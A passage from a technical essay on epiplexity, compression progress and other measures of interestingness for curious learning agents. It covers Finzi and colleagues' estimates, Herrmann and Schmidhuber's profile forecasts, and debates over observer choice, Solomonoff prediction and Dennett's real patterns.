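|P| ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)].

On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from five bits per token to three over the first half million tokens and then stays flat, the area is 500,000 bits. The area is small both for coin tosses, where the curve never falls, and for a trivial pattern, where it falls at once.

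The other estimate, called requential, trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network. The sender and the receiver both have the current student, so the sender only has to send enough bits to correct the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Together, the messages form an explicit description of the trained student. This estimate takes two to ten times as long to compute as the prequential one. The prequential estimate is not rigorous, because the area is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the length of any description, and a description of that length might take too long to unpack.

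Finzi and colleagues found that prequential estimates were typically several times larger than requential ones, although the two usually ranked similar datasets in much the same order. In July 2026, *Requential Coding* reported a much bigger difference. Requential codes were orders of magnitude shorter than prequential ones, and close to one bit per parameter for language models of the best size for their computing budget. Absolute figures from loss curves may therefore be far too high.

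For each budget, Finzi and colleagues look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description. They count the time spent on training as well as on reading the data. Because learning has to fit within the budget, the estimates are closer to a real observer than the definition is in this respect.

### Cellular automata

To see how simple rules create structure, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on elementary cellular automata, which Delahaye and Zenil also used. A transformer received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The test data contained 100 million tokens.

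| Rule | Behaviour | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic and easy to reverse | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Almost none | Maximal |
| 54 | Moving patterns that collide | High | Medium |

Eight bits are enough to specify any of these rules, and they all take the same amount of work to run, but they differ in what a limited observer can learn about the result.

Another experiment with rule 54 compared two ways of predicting the row 64 steps ahead. Some networks predicted it directly, while others wrote out 16 rows, each four steps after the last. With little computing power, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and the epiplexity rose as the budget grew and the networks learned more about the moving patterns. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks did better, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped. Finzi and colleagues think these networks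 had learned the simple rule and now had enough computing power to apply it. They expect such drops to be rare in natural data.

An observer may also need a model longer than the program that made the data. In another experiment, the networks had to predict four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five cells of the starting row hidden. Hiding cells hardly changes the generating program, but the networks had to work out which starting rows were consistent with the cells they had already seen. The computing they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the estimated epiplexity grew too.

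### Chess, text and pictures

The order of the data can change its epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Inferring the moves from the position is much harder than calculating the position from the moves, which is simple. Putting the position first gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets. After further training on 50,000 examples, the networks trained with the position first were no better at chess puzzles than the others, but clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

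The researchers also compared web text, chess games and small greyscale pictures, using networks with up to 160 million parameters and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the highest epiplexity and pictures the lowest, even though the pictures contained the most information in total. More than 99 per cent of that information was unpredictable detail in the pixels.

For larger datasets, they used published scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and training data. In the limit of unlimited computing, their formula for the prequential estimate is

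S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × 𝒟^(1−β),

where 𝒟 is the number of tokens, and D₀ and β describe how the loss falls with more data. The following figures are new calculations from this formula and the constants in the paper, for a trillion tokens of each kind.

| Data | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 billion bits | 2.7 trillion bits | 3.3% |
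| Pictures of 32 × 32 pixels | 5 billion bits | 3.3 trillion bits | 0.15% |
| Pictures as 32 × 32 learned visual tokens | 14 billion bits | 4.8 trillion bits | 0.29% |
| Video as learned visual tokens | 7.5 billion bits | 1.7 trillion bits | 0.45% |

Finzi and colleagues suggest that high epiplexity helps explain why training on text is useful for so many other tasks. They stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because a network may learn much structure that the task doesn't need.

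Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), who include two of the researchers behind the original measure, call this link "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a separate network on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a text collection. Epiplexity and average accuracy on seven other tasks had a correlation of 0.88, but with only five data points the p-value was 0.05, on the border of statistical significance.

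Su and colleagues then built EpiSelect, which repeatedly chooses the kinds of text expected to add the most epiplexity. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy on ten tasks was 43.3 per cent, compared with 42.8 for the best earlier method and 42.2 for ordinary sampling. With a 124-million-parameter model, it scored 39.5 and the earlier method 39.4, which is no real difference. The gains are small, and the tasks measure how useful the text is to a language model, not how interesting it is to a person.

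### Ciphertext followed by its key

Finzi and colleagues don't apply their measure to curious agents, so what follows is a new inference from their definition. Suppose each round of data consists of a terabyte of 1s encrypted with AES under a fresh key, followed by the key. A short model containing AES and the fact that the message is all 1s can describe the whole round. To calculate the probability of a round, the model reads the key at the end, encrypts the 1s and checks the result against the ciphertext. If they match, the probability is 2⁻¹²⁸, so only the 128 bits of the key remain unexplained.

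If AES and the message take 4,000 bits to describe, the totals are as follows.

| Rounds | Total bits saved | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 trillion | 4,000 | 128 |
| 10 | 80 trillion | 4,000 | 1,280 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 trillion | 4,000 | 128,000 |

Schmidhuber's reward grows with every round, but the model needs to contain the cipher only once, so an agent rewarded for growth in epiplexity would earn about 4,000 points in the first round and practically nothing after that. If it already knew AES, it would earn very little even in the first round. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes the same point about simulated markets, whose epiplexity can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code.

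A neural network that reads from beginning to end would probably score zero. It reads the ciphertext before the key and can predict neither, so its loss never falls. If the key came first, a network that could learn AES could predict the ciphertext. Finzi and colleagues prove a related result for a one-way function f that permutes the n-bit strings. Predicting f(x) and then x leaves more bits unpredicted than predicting x and then f(x), and the difference exceeds any fixed multiple of log n as n grows.

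This result depends on how a designer estimates epiplexity. The prequential sum compares the code length of each piece of data when the network first saw it with its code length under the final network. In most of their experiments, Finzi and colleagues measure the final code length on new data. A new terabyte encrypted with an unknown key is still unpredictable, so the estimate stays near zero. If the designer instead measures the final code length on the old data, and the agent has stored the old keys and can run AES, the old data compress to almost nothing. The estimate then becomes Schmidhuber's compression progress again, and it rises by eight trillion bits in every round.

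Su and colleagues use old data this way in a second method, EpiGen. One network generates training data for another network, the learner, and earns a reward when the learner's loss on stored past examples falls. The method improved the learner's average score on a set of language tests. The revealed-key device doesn't threaten EpiGen now, because current networks can't decrypt AES in their weights. A learner that could use ciphers and look up old keys might find the device as rewarding as Schmidhuber's agent would.

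### A superstimulus for epiplexity

Even an exact measure of model length would rate some worthless data highly. Theorem 10 suggests one example, because a random key counts as structure if the observer can use it often enough. A huge telephone directory of random numbers would count as structure in much the same way.

Suppose a machine makes up a 100-gigabyte directory and outputs it ten times, for a terabyte in total. A learner with enough memory incurs loss on each number the first time it appears and predicts it perfectly afterwards. The prequential estimate of the directory's epiplexity is 800 billion bits. The scaling-law formula gives a terabyte of ordinary text only about 33 billion bits, at four characters per token, so the directory scores about 24 times as much. The machine can make up a new directory, and the agent's epiplexity grows again. A slower learner that needed to see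 each number several times would have a larger area under its loss curve.

This machine is less tempting than the revealed-key device in one respect. The device's keys take up almost no memory, but every directory fills another 100 gigabytes, so the agent's memory limits how much it can earn.

Su and colleagues discuss a similar danger in earlier work on artificial curiosity, where a generator could settle on outputs that the learner memorises without gaining any general ability. Those systems often relied on outside checks, such as running generated code. EpiGen uses no such checks, and its success so far comes from a limited set of experiments.

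*PRECOCIAL* (2026) shows that epiplexity can mislead a search even without such an extreme case. It searches for programs whose output is useful for training language models. Across many kinds of program, higher epiplexity went with better prediction of Wikipedia text after training, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and perplexity, a measure of prediction error. But epiplexity was a poor guide within a single search. In two of three searches, a program from the fifth round had higher epiplexity but gave worse results than the final program.

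Approximating epiplexity can introduce further problems. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyses a formula by Zhang and Levin that approximates epiplexity from a spectrum, so that a network can maximise it directly during training. When the spectrum's total is fixed, the formula gives a higher score to a more even spectrum. White noise has an even spectrum, so anyone using the formula as a reward would need to check that noise still scored low.

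*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) suggests a second definition alongside the original, which measures how much an agent's internal state reveals about a variable that describes the environment. The random directory would score zero if the designer left it out of that variable. But the designer would then be deciding in advance what is worth learning, as with the importance weights that Looks proposed.

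### When two models nearly tie

The definition of epiplexity uses a fixed universal machine. As with K^t, switching to another machine changes the total description length by at most the length of an interpreter, provided the time limit allows for the slower simulation. However, the invariance theorem does not limit how much the split between the model and the leftover bits can change.

Müller's record s contains a million coin tosses. If X always equals s, one model of X treats every bit as a coin toss, while another contains a copy of s. The table gives possible lengths on two machines.

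| Model | Length on U | Total on U | Length on V | Total on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses, with a million bits left over | 300 | 1,000,300 | 350 | 1,000,350 |
| Stored copy of s, with nothing left over | 1,000,330 | 1,000,330 | 1,000,320 | 1,000,320 |

The shortest totals on U and V differ by only 20 bits, but the epiplexity is 300 bits on U and 1,000,320 bits on V, so almost all of the record counts as noise on U and as structure on V.

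Near ties also occur with data that people might want to measure, such as the telephone directory. One model can store all the numbers in advance, while another can treat each number as random the first time it appears and copy it after that. Their totals are almost equal, so by the formal definition the epiplexity could be 800 billion bits or a few hundred. An exact tie goes to the shorter program, which gives the smaller figure, but otherwise a difference of a few bits between the totals would decide the answer.

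Finzi and colleagues' own formulas lead to a similar tie for text. A program of a few thousand bits could start with an untrained network, predict each token and then train on it. Its leftover bits would equal the whole area under the loss curve, down to zero. In the limit of unlimited computing, the prequential two-part description trains on as many tokens as it has to describe, and its total is exactly the same area. For a trillion tokens of text, both totals are about 2.75 trillion bits, but the model takes 90 billion bits in one description and a few thousand in the other. (This comparison is also a new calculation.)

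Requential coding can break this tie. It describes the trained network in fewer bits than the prequential estimate, so storing the network gives a shorter total than learning it while coding the text. This settles the split between structure and leftover bits only among the methods tried so far. A short program that learned faster from the same text could give a shorter description than either, and much of what now counts as structure would then count as leftover bits.

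## Predicting further compression from past compression

Compression progress measures learning after it has happened, but a curious agent has to choose what to study beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore propose treating interestingness as a forecast of how much further an agent will compress an object if it keeps working on it. They think this matches everyday usage, in which people call something interesting when they feel there is more to discover in it.

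An agent could try to learn such forecasts from experience, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect this to be hard. An object stops being interesting once the agent has learned it, so the correct forecasts keep changing. Each training example for the forecaster requires a full round of learning, and an agent that learns from large batches can hardly tell which items helped. They also consider using a language model to predict what people would want to learn next, but point out that a machine may learn nothing from data that would teach a person a lot. So they ask how much an agent can predict from only its past progress on the object.

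### Profiles and drops

Their main tool is a curve that shows how the shortest description of a string x depends on the allowed running time. Formally, the profile of x is the set

D_x = {(r, c) : K^r(x) ≤ c},

where K^r(x) is the time-bounded complexity of x with a limit of r steps. The lower edge of this set is the curve, which falls from about the length of x to K(x). A drop at r means that a shorter program exists but needs about r steps to run. A string is logically deep, in a sense that Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, if its curve still drops substantially at very long running times.

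Given the curve up to some time limit, we want to know how likely it is to drop later. To calculate this, Herrmann and Schmidhuber count strings, using a second profile that replaces running time with the number of bits needed to describe a model. A model here is a finite set of strings that contains x, as in the simple version of sophistication. The description of x uses i bits to specify the set and log₂ of the number of strings in the set to specify the position of x within it. Adding one bit to the model's description can always halve the set, which leaves the total length unchanged. The profile drops when a longer model description shortens the total, and the length of the model's description at the last drop is the sophistication of x.

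The Busy Beaver function links the two profiles. BB(i) is the largest number of steps an i-bit program can run before halting. According to a theorem of Vereshchagin and Shen, allowing models of up to i bits has the same effect on the total as allowing programs BB(i) steps, with an error at most proportional to the logarithm of the string's length.

### Three assumptions about where strings come from

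Suppose the last drop came at a model size of m bits and the agent knows the profile up to t bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call the difference t − m the stagnation length. The chance of another drop depends on which strings the agent is likely to meet, so they compare three probability distributions, or priors.

Under the length prior, all strings of the same length are equally likely, as if someone typed the string itself at random. About 2^(k−m) strings have complexity k and a last drop at m. This number shrinks as m grows because a later drop leaves fewer bits free to vary. Each extra bit of stagnation roughly halves the chance of another drop, and the expected saving from a drop is only about two bits.

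The algorithmic prior is the algorithmic probability that Müller tried to average over machines. It gives a string of complexity k a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. Multiplying this by the number of strings gives 2⁻ᵐ, which doesn't depend on k. Large drops are therefore about as likely as small ones, and the expected saving is about half the difference between the current description length and t. The chance of another drop again falls exponentially with the stagnation length.

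The speed prior also penalises long running times. A later drop would require a program that runs for about BB(t) steps instead of BB(m), which is so much longer that the prior assigns the drop a probability of practically zero.

The table gives new calculations from the paper's formulas for an example 1,000-bit string. The string's current best description is 200 bits long, and its last drop is at a model size of 100 bits. The calculations set all unknown factors to one.

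| Stagnation length | Chance of another drop, length prior | Expected saving, length prior | Chance of another drop, algorithmic prior | Expected saving, algorithmic prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 5.9% | 0.12 bits | 85% | 41 bits |
| 10 bits | 0.2% | 0.004 bits | 15% | 6.7 bits |
| 20 bits | 0.0002% | 0.000004 bits | 0.015% | 0.006 bits |

These figures could change a great deal, because the theorems fix the odds only up to an unknown factor. That factor is some power of the string's length, which for 1,000 bits might be a thousand or a million. The exponential decline is certain to outweigh it only when the stagnation length is much greater than the logarithm of the string's length. For the same reason, the proofs don't account for drops of less than logarithmic size, such as the two-bit saving under the length prior.

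Herrmann and Schmidhuber also compare the two priors directly. When the current description length is d bits from t, the algorithmic prior makes another drop about d times as likely as the other prior does, and the expected saving about d²/4 times as large. Their proof treats the unknown factors as equal for both priors and cancels them. But the factors may differ, perhaps by as much as the advantage itself, because the two priors weight the possible drops differently.

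According to the theory, an agent should, other things being equal, work on the object that has most recently become easier to compress. The size and number of earlier drops in compressed length hardly matter. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that existing curiosity methods are often based mainly on the size of the latest progress.

They also doubt that these priors describe the real world well. In biology or the study of weather, they expect a long series of discoveries to continue, so the whole history should matter, not just the latest drop. Nobody has yet defined a prior with this property.

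### Experiments in the May version

The 29 January version of *Position* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) contains only theory. Its formula for the algorithmic prior gives about 2 bits instead of 6.7 for the middle row of the table, because it starts its count of later drops one bit further on and keeps only the largest term of a sum. The May 2026 version revises the formulas and adds experiments on three very simple kinds of computer.

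| System | Programs tried | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems, which delete letters from the front of a word and add others at the end | Every set of rules up to a combined length of 13, starting from "aaa" | About 120 million |
| Rule 110, a cellular automaton, on a ring of 512 cells | Every starting pattern up to 25 cells long | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck, a programming language with eight one-character commands | Every program of up to 11 commands, without the command for reading input | About 2.3 billion |

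Each program ran for at most 100,000 steps. For every output that several programs produced at different speeds, Herrmann and Schmidhuber plotted program length against running time, then weighted the outputs to imitate each prior. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as more steps passed since the last drop. It was usually highest under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, it was higher than the theory suggests, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

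These results support the exponential rule only loosely. The sample excludes outputs with only one known program, which never compress further. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also say in an undated draft that they removed every tag-system output that showed no drop in length. This selection makes progress look more common than it would be for an agent that also encounters noise.

The programs are also too short to test pseudorandom data. Eleven Brainfuck commands hold about 31 bits of information, too few to encode a generator with a 128-bit seed. Because the researchers ran every program, they already knew the shortest ones and did not have to search for them as an agent would.

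### Time on the Busy Beaver scale

On an ordinary time axis, a drop's position depends on the speed of the reference machine. Herrmann and Schmidhuber avoid this by measuring time in Busy Beaver units, so that BB(i) steps count as i. If machine U can simulate machine V step by step using a c-bit interpreter, every i-bit program on V has a counterpart on U that is i + c bits long and runs for at least as many steps. So BB(i) on V is at most BB(i + c) on U, however slow the simulation is. If V also has a c-bit interpreter for U, changing the machine moves a drop by at most about c units.

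*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) uses the same scale to turn astronomical running times into numbers comparable with program lengths.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that the scale abstracts away machine dependence, and they cite Müller on how hard it is to justify any one machine as the most basic. But the results still depend on the length of the interpreter between machines. The compressed length of Müller's record of a million coin tosses never drops on an ordinary machine, but it drops to one bit almost at once on a machine with the record built in. Busy Beaver units cannot remove this difference, because the interpreter between the two machines is a million bits long.

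The drawback is that most of the running times are physically unattainable, as the paper states. The Busy Beaver function eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate. A loop that counts to a trillion takes perhaps 25 characters, or 200 bits, so anything that happens within a trillion steps falls within the first 200 units of the scale. The theory mainly describes drops beyond that point, which no agent will ever see. The experiments avoid this problem by using ordinary steps, but they cannot confirm the theory in the range for which Herrmann and Schmidhuber proved it.

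### A seeded string

The profile of the million-bit string from the generator with a 128-bit seed reaches 4,128 bits at 100 million steps and falls little or not at all after that. On the Busy Beaver scale, the whole drop lies within the first 200 units, so the string is logically shallow. Anyone who forecast from its true profile would soon expect no further progress.

An observer without the seed sees no drop, however long it works. The profile leaves out the time needed to find a description, so it shows the saving as already available to anyone with 100 million steps.

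The same difficulty affects some of the objects that Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider richest. They expect study of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal with endless fine detail, to produce one drop after another. But only an observer who doesn't yet know the formula can make this long series of discoveries. A short program can draw any ordinary picture of the set fairly quickly, so the picture's profile falls early and then stays flat, much like the seeded string's.

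A sentence in the January version might help: in practice, the known part of the profile corresponds to "the best compression achieved so far under a fixed compute budget". On this reading, the seeded string has a flat curve at a million bits for an observer without the seed, which describes that observer correctly. The forecast of no further progress is also correct as long as nobody reveals the seed.

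However, the theorems don't apply to this curve. They count strings whose true profile matches the known part exactly, but the best compression achieved so far gives only an upper bound on the true profile. For the seeded string, that bound is 995,872 bits above the true profile. A flat curve might come from coin tosses or an encrypted file, and the observer can't determine which is more likely by counting strings with flat profiles.

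The May version omits the sentence and instead assumes that a "well-calibrated system" will stay close to the true profile. Calibration in the usual sense is not enough to ensure this. A predictor that gives every bit of the seeded string an even chance of being 1 is well calibrated, because about half the bits are 1s, but its description is as far from the true profile as a stored copy is. If one-way functions exist, no efficient system can stay close to the profile on such data.

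The practical reading works better when the observer learns and decompresses data by the same method. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's example is a neural network, for which they count training steps as running time. In prequential coding, the receiver repeats the sender's training to decode the data, so training time is part of the time needed to run the description. The learning curve then gives the lengths of descriptions that an actual decoder can use, although these may be far longer than the shortest possible.

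An accurate record of an observer's progress can lead to a wrong forecast. An agent that searches for an AES key with 40 unknown bits, as in the forum game, has no partial success before it finds the key, which takes at most 18 minutes. At the start, the chance of success in the next second is about 1 in 1,100. After 17 minutes of failure, it is about 1 in 80. An agent that followed a rule favouring recent progress would therefore give up even as its chance of success rose.

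Herrmann and Schmidhuber could reply that this agent should use a different prior. They compare paying attention to an object's content to choosing a prior, and they expect a mature agent to develop separate priors for different kinds of data. An agent that knows it is searching for a key can forecast correctly, but it does so by using what it knows about the cipher and the number of keys left, and the shape of the curve doesn't improve the forecast.

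The rule has the opposite effect with Yudkowsky's device. The agent makes a huge compression saving every 17 minutes, so its latest progress on the device is nearly always more recent than its progress on any scientific project. An agent that followed the rule would keep going back to the device.

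## Relative to an observer without being arbitrary

A million bits of output from a pseudorandom generator score zero for an observer that already knows the seed and almost a million for one that is about to learn it. A critic could object that the score changes with the observer, or that nothing justifies choosing one observer over another. These objections are separate, because a value can depend on the observer without being arbitrary, as velocity does.

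A book on a train table can be at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Physicists don't have to decide which is the true velocity, because the laws of physics take the same form for a steadily moving train as for the track. When people need a single figure, their purpose usually determines the frame of reference. For example, speed limits use speed relative to the road because it affects how dangerous a car is to pedestrians.

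The description length of given data, like the velocity of an object, is a matter of fact once we specify the observer. But a change of reference frame alters every velocity by the same amount, so two cars that approach each other at 30 km/h do so in both frames. By contrast, changing from an ordinary machine to Müller's U_bad shortens one string's description by nearly a million bits and lengthens every other string's by one bit. A designer can therefore give a chosen string almost any score while barely changing the others.

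We also have no formula for converting one observer's description length into another's. The invariance theorem limits how much the shortest descriptions can differ, but we generally have to run a real observer on the data to find out how many bits it needs. The choice of observer therefore needs more justification than the choice of a reference frame, and theorists could try to justify it in at least five ways.

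### The agent itself, or people in general

The simplest choice of observer is the agent that will act on the score, with its own language and computing budget, as Schmidhuber intended. Only the agent's own prospects of learning matter when it decides what to look at next. The result is also easy to check, because anyone who inspects the agent's memory can see, for example, that a file has shrunk from 1,000 bits to 120.

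However, the agent's designer has to choose its language. An agent built around U_bad really would save almost a million bits on Müller's coin tosses, but that is no reason to build it. Schmidhuber rewards compression because a better explanation of the past helps an agent predict the future and achieve its other goals. A designer could use the same standard to choose the language, by testing which one helps the agent most with those goals. That would justify the choice, but the justification would come from outside the theory of compression.

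Human beings are the obvious choice of observer for a theory of human taste. But people differ from one another, and the best-fitting description language in the experiments even differed between melodies and rows of animals. Expert chess players can reproduce a position from a real game very accurately but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random, while novices find both equally hard. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses this example to show how much knowledge affects the patterns people see.

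Whether an observer notices a pattern also depends on the notation. Dennett describes a picture of 900 dots with black and white stripes, each ten dots wide. People can see the stripes even when the picture is quite noisy. If someone rewrites the noisy picture in hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, it looks like a random string because the digits don't line up with the stripes.

A theory of human interest also has to specify whether people may use computers. If they may, a person with a laptop can save eight trillion bits when Yudkowsky's device reveals its key. If they may not, the theory leaves out most of modern astronomy, because nobody could compress its data by hand.

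### Every efficient observer

A theorist could avoid choosing a particular observer by considering all observers that run in polynomial time. Ordinary machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so this class stays the same when the machine changes. If one-way functions exist, no observer in the class can tell a good pseudorandom generator's output from coin tosses, whatever language it uses. This result depends less on the observer than any other in the subject.

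But the result concerns generators whose seeds grow without limit, and it gives no value for a single finite string. For any particular string, the class includes a program with that string built in. It also includes a program that tries all 2¹²⁸ seeds of a fixed generator, because a constant factor of 2¹²⁸ doesn't affect whether the running time is polynomial. An observer that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps also counts as efficient, though it would need 10³⁰⁰ steps for a 1,000-bit input.

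The invariance theorem has a similar limit. It makes the choice of machine unimportant only if we fix the machines first and then let the data grow, as Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction*. When an agent is deciding whether to study a particular file, the data is already fixed, so the choice of machine can still matter.

For real files, cryptographers give concrete numbers, such as the number of steps in the best known attack on AES. These numbers are useful, but the step count depends on the machine, and the best known attack can change over time.

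### A standard compressor

Another option is to choose one compression program and use it for everyone. In *Coherence Progress*, Schaul, Pape, Schmidhuber and colleagues designed a measure of interestingness for this purpose. It works with any fixed compressor, meaning one that retains nothing from earlier files. An adaptive compressor, by contrast, might learn from one English text that "happ" is usually followed by "y" and use this to shorten the next text.

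The measure has three steps. Let l(a) be the compressed length of a set of items a. The compression similarity of two sets is the number of bits saved by compressing them together:

s(a,b) = l(a) + l(b) − l(a ∪ b).

The coherence of a history is the average similarity between its two parts over all the ways to split it in two. One part may be empty, in which case the similarity is zero. Coherence progress is how much the coherence rises when a new item is added to the history.

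Schaul and colleagues work out the case where every item is a copy of the same incompressible string. Splitting the history saves the length of one copy if both sides contain copies, and nothing otherwise. For a string of 1,000 bits, their formula gives the following values.

| Copies in the history | Coherence | Progress from the latest copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 750 | 250 |
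| 4 | 875 | 125 |

Unrelated random strings and a blank page both score zero. But a second copy of pure noise scores 500 bits, even if the compressor can already compress repeats. Schmidhuber's measure would score that copy at zero for an observer that already recognised repeats.

The researchers tested their measure on the 50 longest Wikipedia articles about animals and 50 about the films with the most Oscars. They averaged the results from 200 random splits, because there are far too many splits to try them all. A program that started from the article on humans and always added the highest-scoring animal chose the chimpanzee, the hippopotamus, the jaguar and the leopard. It never chose an empty article or a scrambled one. In another test, films scored higher than animals after a history of five films, but the two became about equally interesting once the history contained a few animals.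 The researchers think these scores are arguably similar to human judgements, but they didn't ask anyone to rate the articles.

The best argument for a standard compressor is that everyone who uses it gets the same answer. Schaul and colleagues suggest that a shop could estimate how interesting a new book will be to a customer before anyone has rated it.

The main objection is that standard compressors give different results. Given two copies of a 100-kilobyte file of random bytes, gzip finds no similarity because it looks back only 32 kilobytes. xz looks back several megabytes and finds a similarity of about 800,000 bits. People could adopt either program by convention, but only knowledge of the task can show which is better for it.

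A fixed compressor also cannot learn. Schaul and colleagues divide compression progress into coherence progress, which comes from new data, and learning progress, which comes from improving the compressor. Their measure leaves out learning progress, so it gives no reward for discovering a law that gzip cannot express.

The same limitation protects it against the revealed-key device, because gzip knows nothing about AES and finds no connection between the ciphertext and the key. A fixed compressor that tried every item as a key would lose this protection. Half of all splits separate a key from its ciphertext, so each round would add half of eight trillion bits to the coherence. (These applications to gzip, xz and the device are new calculations.)

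### Agreement among many observers

Instead of relying on one program, a theorist could combine the predictions of many. Sterkenburg describes a standard method, which gives each predictor a starting weight and takes a weighted average of their predictions, with more weight going to those that have predicted well so far. For any data, the combined predictor's code is at most log₂(1/w) bits longer than that of a predictor with starting weight w. If 1,024 predictors have equal starting weights, the combined code is therefore at most ten bits longer than the best predictor's code.

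This lets a single member spoil the panel. If one of the 1,024 members is built around U_bad, the panel describes Müller's million coin tosses in about eleven bits. A majority vote would exclude that member, but it would also exclude anyone who knew something the others didn't. In April 2008, nearly every expert would have wrongly called the output of Debian's OpenSSL unpredictable, and they would have outvoted Luciano Bello, who found the fault. Weighting the members doesn't avoid the problem, since Müller's theorem rules out natural weights based on imitation alone.

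A better test is whether one observer can pass its description to the others. Bello could give them the fault and the process number, and they could reproduce the output on their own machines. The owner of U_bad can offer only the program 0, which is useless without the built-in table. To make it work on other machines, the owner would have to send all million bits.

Rathmanner and Hutter similarly use short interpreters to identify natural machines, but this test requires only a short translation of one description. The result still depends on the language because the translation adds some bits, which matters for short melodies.

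### Neth's dilemma

The largest possible panel would contain every predictor that a computer can run. In principle it could learn any computable pattern, but no computer could run it. Sterkenburg gives a short proof based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If a program could compute the panel's predictions, a second program could use them to always output a bit that the panel rates no more likely than the other. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the panel would never predict it better than by guessing, which contradicts its ability to learn any computable pattern.

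Solomonoff's predictor faces the same limit. It predicts the next bit by comparing the algorithmic probabilities of the two possible continuations, which depend on a reference machine. Critics object that the machine is arbitrary, and the predictor's defenders answer that predictors based on different machines eventually agree. If U has a 500-bit interpreter for V, the predictor on U gives every string at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ times the probability that the predictor on V does, so it never falls more than 500 bits behind, however much data it sees. A theorem about learning then shows that the predictions converge with probability one, although Sterkenburg notes that they never converge on some exceptional sequences. Critics also object that nobody can run the predictor, and its defenders answer that computers can approximate it.

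In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that defenders cannot use both replies. Any approximation that a computer can run fails on some computable sequence, and different approximations can fail on different sequences. For example, a predictor that gives every bit an even chance fails on an endless row of zeros, because it always uses one bit per zero. Another predictor may detect the pattern after a few dozen zeros and use almost no more bits from then on. No amount of further data will make the two agree. A defender can therefore choose predictors that are guaranteed to agree but that nobody can run, or predictors that can be run but may disagree forever.

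One response is that an agent could hold the ideal probabilities and use the approximation only for calculation. Neth doubts this, because a physical agent can presumably represent and act on only computable probabilities. Another response is to allow only approximations that agree on which sequences are impossible. These would converge, but they would all have to rule out some computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid such assumptions. A third response is to accept that every observer starts with its own assumptions, and Neth's argument doesn't count against anyone who already believed that.

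Sterkenburg goes further and argues that "approximate the ideal" is empty advice, because for any prediction program, someone can build a universal machine on which that program counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. He recommends asking instead which assumptions suit the data at hand. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), he had already argued that the supposedly objective notion of simplicity in Solomonoff's theory is a specific assumption about the data, which Sterkenburg calls effectiveness.

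The ideal predictor would be a poor choice of observer for measuring interestingness even if people could run it, because an observer that always has the shortest program has nothing left to learn. The dilemma also concerns guarantees over unlimited time, so it doesn't show that two good compressors will produce increasingly different results on the finite files people give them.

### Patterns that nobody can find

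Dennett's essay is mainly about whether beliefs are real, but he approaches the question through patterns in data. Sending one of his 900-dot pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits, and he calls this description the bit map. A picture with clear stripes and a few stray dots takes fewer bits, because the sender can describe the stripes and list the exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that people miss, and he thinks those patterns would have been there all along.

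Suppose that the device encrypts a terabyte of 1s and then destroys the only copy of the key. A description of about 200 bits still exists, so by Dennett's criterion the ciphertext contains a real pattern. He would probably accept this. In a footnote, he says that the output of a computer's random number generator is not truly random, because a short subroutine produces it. He also compares someone looking for patterns in a complicated simulation to a cryptographer with a new piece of ciphertext. (If the device had used a random key as long as the message, there would almost certainly be no shorter description and no pattern.)

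But Dennett is uneasy about patterns that nobody can detect. One of his pictures contains so much noise that the stripes have vanished. He writes that "indiscernible pattern" sounds self-contradictory, because a pattern is by definition something that an observer might recognise. That picture may still count as patterned by his criterion, since he made the noise with a pseudorandom generator. If the generator's code and seed take fewer than 900 bits, they describe the picture more briefly than the bit map does, even though the stripes no longer help to shorten the description.

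Another test from Dennett is whether someone could get rich by betting on the data. It gives a different answer for the ciphertext, because nobody without the key could. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes few. Both can get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which pattern is right. Which pattern each of them chooses depends on how much calculation they can do, but whether they make money does not depend on their opinions.

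Whether a short description exists depends on the data and the language used to describe it, not on whether anyone ever finds the description. Interestingness, in Schmidhuber's sense, requires an observer that can find it. The ciphertext therefore has a real pattern but scores zero for every observer with realistic computing limits.

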